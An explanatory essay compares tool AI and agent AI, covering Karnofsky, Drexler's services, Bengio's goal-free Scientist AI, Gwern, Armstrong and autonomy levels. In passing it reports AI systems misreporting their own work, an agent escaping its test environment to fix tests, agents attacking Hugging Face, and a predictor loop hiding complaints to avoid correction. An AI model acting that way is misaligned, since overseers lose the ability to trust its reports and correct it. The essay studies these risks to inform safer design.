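Half of this has proved true of language models. Separating proposals from actions is easy, because the scaffold controls whether a refund is issued. A company can turn the ticket agent into a tool by sending each of its requests to a manager for approval. But a language model has no list of scored options for a programmer to display. The same trained network writes both the proposal and the explanation, and its training may have rewarded explanations that people liked. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports about its own work show that such explanations can mislead.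 Karnofsky allowed that some routes to general AI might rule out a tool mode, but thought most of them would also rule out designing a safe utility function by hand. That seems right, since nobody writes a utility function into a language model either.

Karnofsky also anticipated the objection that a tool may need more data to score its options, and that collecting data is an action. He would give the tool a small set of safe actions, such as querying a database, and have it ask for anything else. He also suggested that programmers could drop particular steps of human review once experience showed they were unnecessary. This is sensible, but it could gradually turn the tool into an agent.

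The other objection was that people would build agents anyway in a race for power. Karnofsky replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of safe agents, so the remedy was to stop them from launching an agent. Companies have since built agents in something like a race, but they also spend money on making them safer, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Karnofsky's reply doesn't cover developers like these, who can benefit from research on safe agents.

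### Agents as one service among many

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) also thought that researchers had settled on agents too quickly. Studies of superintelligence usually modelled AI as the mind of a rational agent, a concept that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* summarises the alternative as future AI that looks a lot like current AI, but better. Its example is Google Translate. A translation program may need an enormous amount of knowledge about the world, but it uses that knowledge only to translate.

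In Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services, general intelligence belongs to a large collection of services rather than to any one system. One service might translate, another might design circuits and a third might look for faults in the designs. When no existing service can do a job, developers use AI to build one that can. Some of the services they build are agents, for jobs such as driving a car. Drexler restricts the goal of every service, including the agents. Each has a limited task and a limited budget, and its goal doesn't extend to what happens after the task is done.

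Building capable AI without a complete agent should reduce the risk of an agent that keeps improving itself until nobody can control it. AI could still speed up AI research, but this would produce a better range of products, and people would choose which ones to use. Systems with limited goals should also have less reason to seek power. For example, a system that has to finish a translation by noon gains little from acquiring a data centre or continuing to run afterwards.

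Even a service that only gives advice can have a bad incentive, depending on how its developers score it. Suppose a service can advise the ticket company's managers to fix the billing software, which is worth 10 points to the company, or to send out vouchers, which is worth 4. Managers accept the first recommendation 30% of the time and the second 90% of the time. If developers score the service on how often managers accept its advice, it will recommend vouchers, or learn to oversell whatever it recommends. Drexler proposes scoring advice by the result expected *if* someone accepts it. The service then recommends the repair and gains nothing by overselling it.

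In 2023, after language models had become widespread, he reviewed his own predictions. He said he had meant to add to work on agents, not replace it, and had assumed its concerns were important. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single general technology could translate, summarise and write code. This weakened his argument that a general agent would be much more complicated to build. He now thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed, and that people would probably develop them even though services made them less necessary.

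Drexler's account still describes much of what companies sell, such as the same language model rented out to sort email in one place and book flights in another. However, the services are less separate than he imagined, because a bad tendency in the shared model can appear in all of them. The patchwork hypothesis also suggests that limiting each service does not automatically limit the whole collection. Drexler warned that services could help people build dangerous agents, and he expected the main threat to come from irresponsible, power-hungry or malicious people.

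### How Scientist AI would work

Under both proposals, a system could still have acquired a goal of its own in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes building a system with no goals of its own, called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without trying to bring any of them about. Yoshua Bengio leads this research at the nonprofit LawZero, whose design principle is that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one future to another.

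The system has two parts. A world model generates theories about the causes of what it has observed, and gives each theory a weight proportional to

2^(−L) × P(data | theory),

where L is the length of the theory in bits. A theory gains weight by making the data likely and loses half its weight for every extra bit it takes to state. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over all the theories according to their weights.

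Suppose the ticket agent wants to refund 500 customers whose records show two charges. According to one theory, a fault charged them twice. According to another, the fault only duplicated the records, and each customer paid once. The second theory is two bits longer, which cuts its weight to a quarter, but it makes the details of the records twice as likely. The weights are therefore in the ratio 1 to ½, or two thirds and one third. If the refund has a 3% chance of being a costly mistake under the first theory and a 90% chance under the second, the overall probability is

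⅔ × 0.03 + ⅓ × 0.90 = 0.32.

A system that used only the most likely theory would report 3% and approve the refund. Bengio and colleagues consider this kind of overconfidence a serious hazard. They say ordinary training encourages it, because a network can do equally well in training by assigning all probability to one of several good explanations.

Scientist AI would also separate what people write from what is true. A language model learns that customers often write "I was charged twice". Scientist AI would treat that sentence as an observation with several possible causes. For example, the company may have charged the customer twice, or the customer may have made up the claim to get money. Scientist AI could then estimate how likely the customer is to be telling the truth, which differs from estimating what the customer will write next.

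No computer could go through every possible theory, so a neural network would approximate the answers. The single best solution to its training objective is the correct probabilities given the world model, and more computing power should bring the network closer to them. Bengio and colleagues say that current models, by contrast, tend to become more deceptive with more computing power. But the network is guaranteed to reach the correct probabilities only in the limit of unlimited computing power. They acknowledge that a real network could overlook a good theory altogether, and that researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

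Scientist AI could help with science by suggesting experiments. With weights of two thirds and one third on the two explanations, the uncertainty about the double charges is 0.92 bits. Checking the customers' bank statements would remove all of it and rereading the same database would remove none, so Scientist AI would suggest checking the statements, and people would do so. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. Bengio and colleagues specify that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards.

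### What makes agency dangerous, and how it could return

Bengio and colleagues argue that people can lose control of an AI system only if it has intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning the ability to affect the world. A brilliant person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move, has intelligence and goals but no affordances. Their proposed Scientist AI would be very intelligent but have no goals, and its affordances would be limited to reporting probabilities. In principle, removing any one of the three is enough to prevent loss of control. The researchers restrict both goals and affordances because agency is a matter of degree and a single restriction might not fully hold.

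Some researchers call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it gains one if its designers count one kind of error twice as heavily as another. Any sensible spam filter would therefore qualify, since its designers would treat deleting real mail as a worse error than letting spam through. Such a preference falls far short of a plan, but this broad definition suits researchers who want to detect agency early.

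Bengio and colleagues describe several ways in which agency could return. People act on predictions, so even a system that only answers questions affects the world. If its training rewarded accuracy over the long run, it could score better by making the world more predictable. They therefore want to train it on fixed data, so that it can improve its score only by changing its own parameters. It would also start fresh with every question, so it would have no memory in which to keep a goal.

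Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to deal with. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if its customers stay calm and a 95% chance if they panic. If the system publishes a prediction of 5%, they stay calm, and if it publishes 95%, they panic. Either prediction would be correct once people had read it, so an honest system could publish either one, and its choice would largely determine whether the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues would ask for the probability on the assumption that nobody sees the answer. Customers who see no prediction stay calm, so the only correct answer is then 5%.

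This removes the choice, but the resulting answer is sometimes not useful. If a navigation service predicts traffic as though no driver will see the prediction, it may send thousands of drivers down the same empty side road. The researchers would use a second copy of Scientist AI to check whether releasing an answer would do harm, but this check alone would not improve the answer.

Questions that assume something impossible cause a similar problem. The probability is then 0/0, as it was for the agent reasoning about an action it would never take, so any answer satisfies the training objective. A system with a hidden preference could choose answers that further that preference, so a guardrail would have to detect and refuse such questions.

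A theory might contain a hidden agenda as well as an explanation of the data. Bengio and colleagues think this unlikely, because an agenda that takes 10 extra bits to state would reduce a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. This penalty works well against a goal added from scratch. But any good theory of a world full of people already has to describe agents with agendas, so adding a hidden one might take fewer extra bits than it seems. The researchers say this threat needs more study.

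Finally, someone could ask Scientist AI for plans. Picking the plans most likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward, and could bring back the same loopholes and instrumental goals. The proposal relies on the guardrail here too.

Most of the public case for the design is still theoretical. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a paper giving a mathematical safety case for it. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources. LawZero called these resources essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale, which suggests that the large-scale tests were still to come.

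Other researchers have built scientific agents called AI Scientists, a name easily confused with Scientist AI. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that independently carries a research project from the first idea to a finished paper. One of its manuscripts passed peer review at a workshop of a 2025 machine-learning conference. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that the British funding agency is experimenting with systems that propose experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to choose the next ones. These projects show that people want to automate the steps Scientist AI would leave to them, but they don't prove that science needs agents. Bengio and colleagues point to programs that predict how proteins fold, which have advanced biology without pursuing goals.

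### Agents may be better at thinking, too

The usual explanation for this demand is that people slow machines down. Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which was later expanded, begins with that argument. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the whole process. People can also make the results worse. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, the humans chose most of the moves at first, but by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, including clicking on the wrong square. Most customers also want the outcome rather than advice. A traveller uses Google Maps to get somewhere, and would often rather not drive at all.

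Gwern's more original argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions improves learning and computation. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to compute. A program can choose which examples to train on, which network designs to try and which new data to collect.

The gain can be very large. Suppose the company wants to find the score above which a message is spam, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. If people label randomly chosen messages, it will need on the order of 1,000 labels. A program that chooses which message people label next can halve the remaining range each time, so it needs about 10 labels, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern's example of learning through action is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved from professional level to well beyond any human by playing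 against itself.

Gwern adds what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent should never do worse than a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This is because an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

Much of this evidence concerns harmless choices. The program that picks messages to label does not need a model of its users, a long-term plan or a reason to avoid being switched off. It is an agent only under a definition broad enough to include a calculator. Bengio and colleagues also want their system to choose informative experiments. Gwern shows that it is useless to forbid a system from making any choices, but it does not follow that a system learns better by pursuing broad goals in the world.

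The AI systems companies have built since 2016 partly support each side. Gwern wrote that a tool gives its best guess from a fixed set of data, and that adding data probably won't help much. Language models then acquired broad abilities by predicting a fixed body of text, but developers have since added more and more reinforcement learning, especially for coding agents. The economic prediction has held up better, since companies now compete to sell agents.

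*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the AI-risk website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training an AI system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, so engineers can't keep it a docile tool just by wanting to. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests. The example is a good reason not to trust a model that has tools and a task, but it is weaker evidence about a system that only answers questions, because o1 already had the means to act.

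### When the best plan is an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong describes another way that a tool might turn into an agent. He imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anyone the owner could hire. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal.

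Suppose the ticket company has a backlog of 10,000 tickets and asks a planning tool how to clear it cheaply. The tool compares hiring temporary staff, paying overtime and letting the tool answer customers directly. The last option is by far the cheapest, so a tool that reports its results accurately recommends it. Armstrong points out that a plan could be less explicit. It could involve copying the tool's software into another system, or arranging for people to always consult the tool and follow its suggestions.

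One reader commented that Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, and that a tool told to do a limited job and stop would likewise not create an agent that carried on. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only the tool, and the plan it suggests could still create an agent. He seems to be right about general planners, but his argument requires a tool that can consider almost any plan and has a model of its own abilities. It does not apply to Google Maps, which plans only routes, none of which includes giving it control of the car.

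For a tool's plan to cause harm, someone must also carry it out. The user Karnofsky describes could read the recommendation and refuse. The danger would be greater if the tool concealed what the plan involved, and Armstrong says it might, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it. A tool without preferences would have no motive to conceal anything, but its summary might still omit the most important drawback.

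In practice, companies have turned their models into agents openly, and no tool had to trick them into it with a plan that hid its purpose. They worked out for themselves that this was the cheapest plan. Another commenter on the essay came closer to what happened by asking how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time.

### A loop around a predictor

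A predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could do this to Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer, and including the result in the next question. The tool-use loop turns a language model into an agent in much the same way. The goal comes from the question and the ability to act comes from ordinary software, so the predictor itself needs neither.

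Scientist AI would keep some of its intended benefits inside the loop. An honest predictor would add no aims of its own to the instruction, whereas a trained language model may have tendencies nobody wrote down. If the company discovered that its agent was closing tickets without solving them, it could look for the fault in the instruction or the loop.

Instrumental goals could return, however. Suppose the company asks what an agent would do to close as many tickets as possible, and the true answer is that it would hide complaints from the manager. An honest predictor gives that answer, and the loop hides the complaints. The predictor has no goal of avoiding correction, but the system as a whole avoids it. The company could have the same predictor check each action for harm before the loop carries it out. Someone with bad intentions would leave that check out, which is why Bengio and colleagues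 say their design also needs laws and security measures.

*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that promoting tools could make matters worse. If language models become excellent planners before anyone builds good agents, the first agents will be able to use all that planning ability at once. The post suggests that it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while the tools are still weak. The argument holds only if agents are inevitable and would otherwise arrive long after the planning tools. So far the gap has been short, because developers build agents from each new model almost as soon as they have it.

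### Limiting autonomy by degree

If companies are going to build agents, they can still decide how much control to give them. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose a limit. The researchers worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents later attacked. They divide systems into five levels according to how much of a program's behaviour the model decides, which the ticket company's software can illustrate:

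| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a ticket for a member of staff |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths to take | Sends a ticket to billing or to technical support |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details | Fills in and submits one refund request |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | Investigates a ticket, issues a refund and replies |
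| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own programs to deal with the backlog |

Mitchell and colleagues object only to the last level, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, because such systems could override human control. They base their objection on how values such as accuracy, safety and privacy fare as autonomy increases. At the lowest level, an inaccurate model produces a wrong summary. A model with tools may choose the wrong tool, and its errors can build on one another over many steps. More autonomous agents can do more for their users, including people with disabilities, but they are also more likely to replace workers. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

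The levels help a company see what it could change. For example, it could move the ticket agent down a level by having a person decide after each step whether to continue. But the levels measure who controls the program, which is only loosely related to how much harm it can do. A model that makes a single tool call could transfer a million dollars, while an agent that writes its own code to get through a maze game, as GPT-6 Astra did, may be unable to affect anything outside the game.

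It is also unclear where the limit falls. Under the table alone, every coding agent that writes and runs a program is fully autonomous, and companies sell many of these. But under the written definition, such an agent is acceptable as long as it stays within its constraints, so the proposal depends on how well those constraints work. OpenAI had intended its agents to work alone in a restricted environment, so a rule against agents designed to exceed their constraints might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

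The analysis draws on earlier research, news reports and companies' descriptions of their own products. It gives good reasons to expect more kinds of failure as autonomy increases, but it does not measure how often they happen at each level. The pressure that Gwern described also remains, because a company that accepts the limit may lose business to one that doesn't, unless a law or an agreement binds both.

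Keeping people involved takes less of their time if they don't have to approve everything. A manager who spends a minute checking each ticket can check 60 an hour. If the agent handles routine tickets alone and refers the riskiest 5% to the manager, those 60 checks are enough for 1,200 tickets. The company then has to make sure the riskiest tickets reach the manager, and it should be wary of letting the agent choose them.
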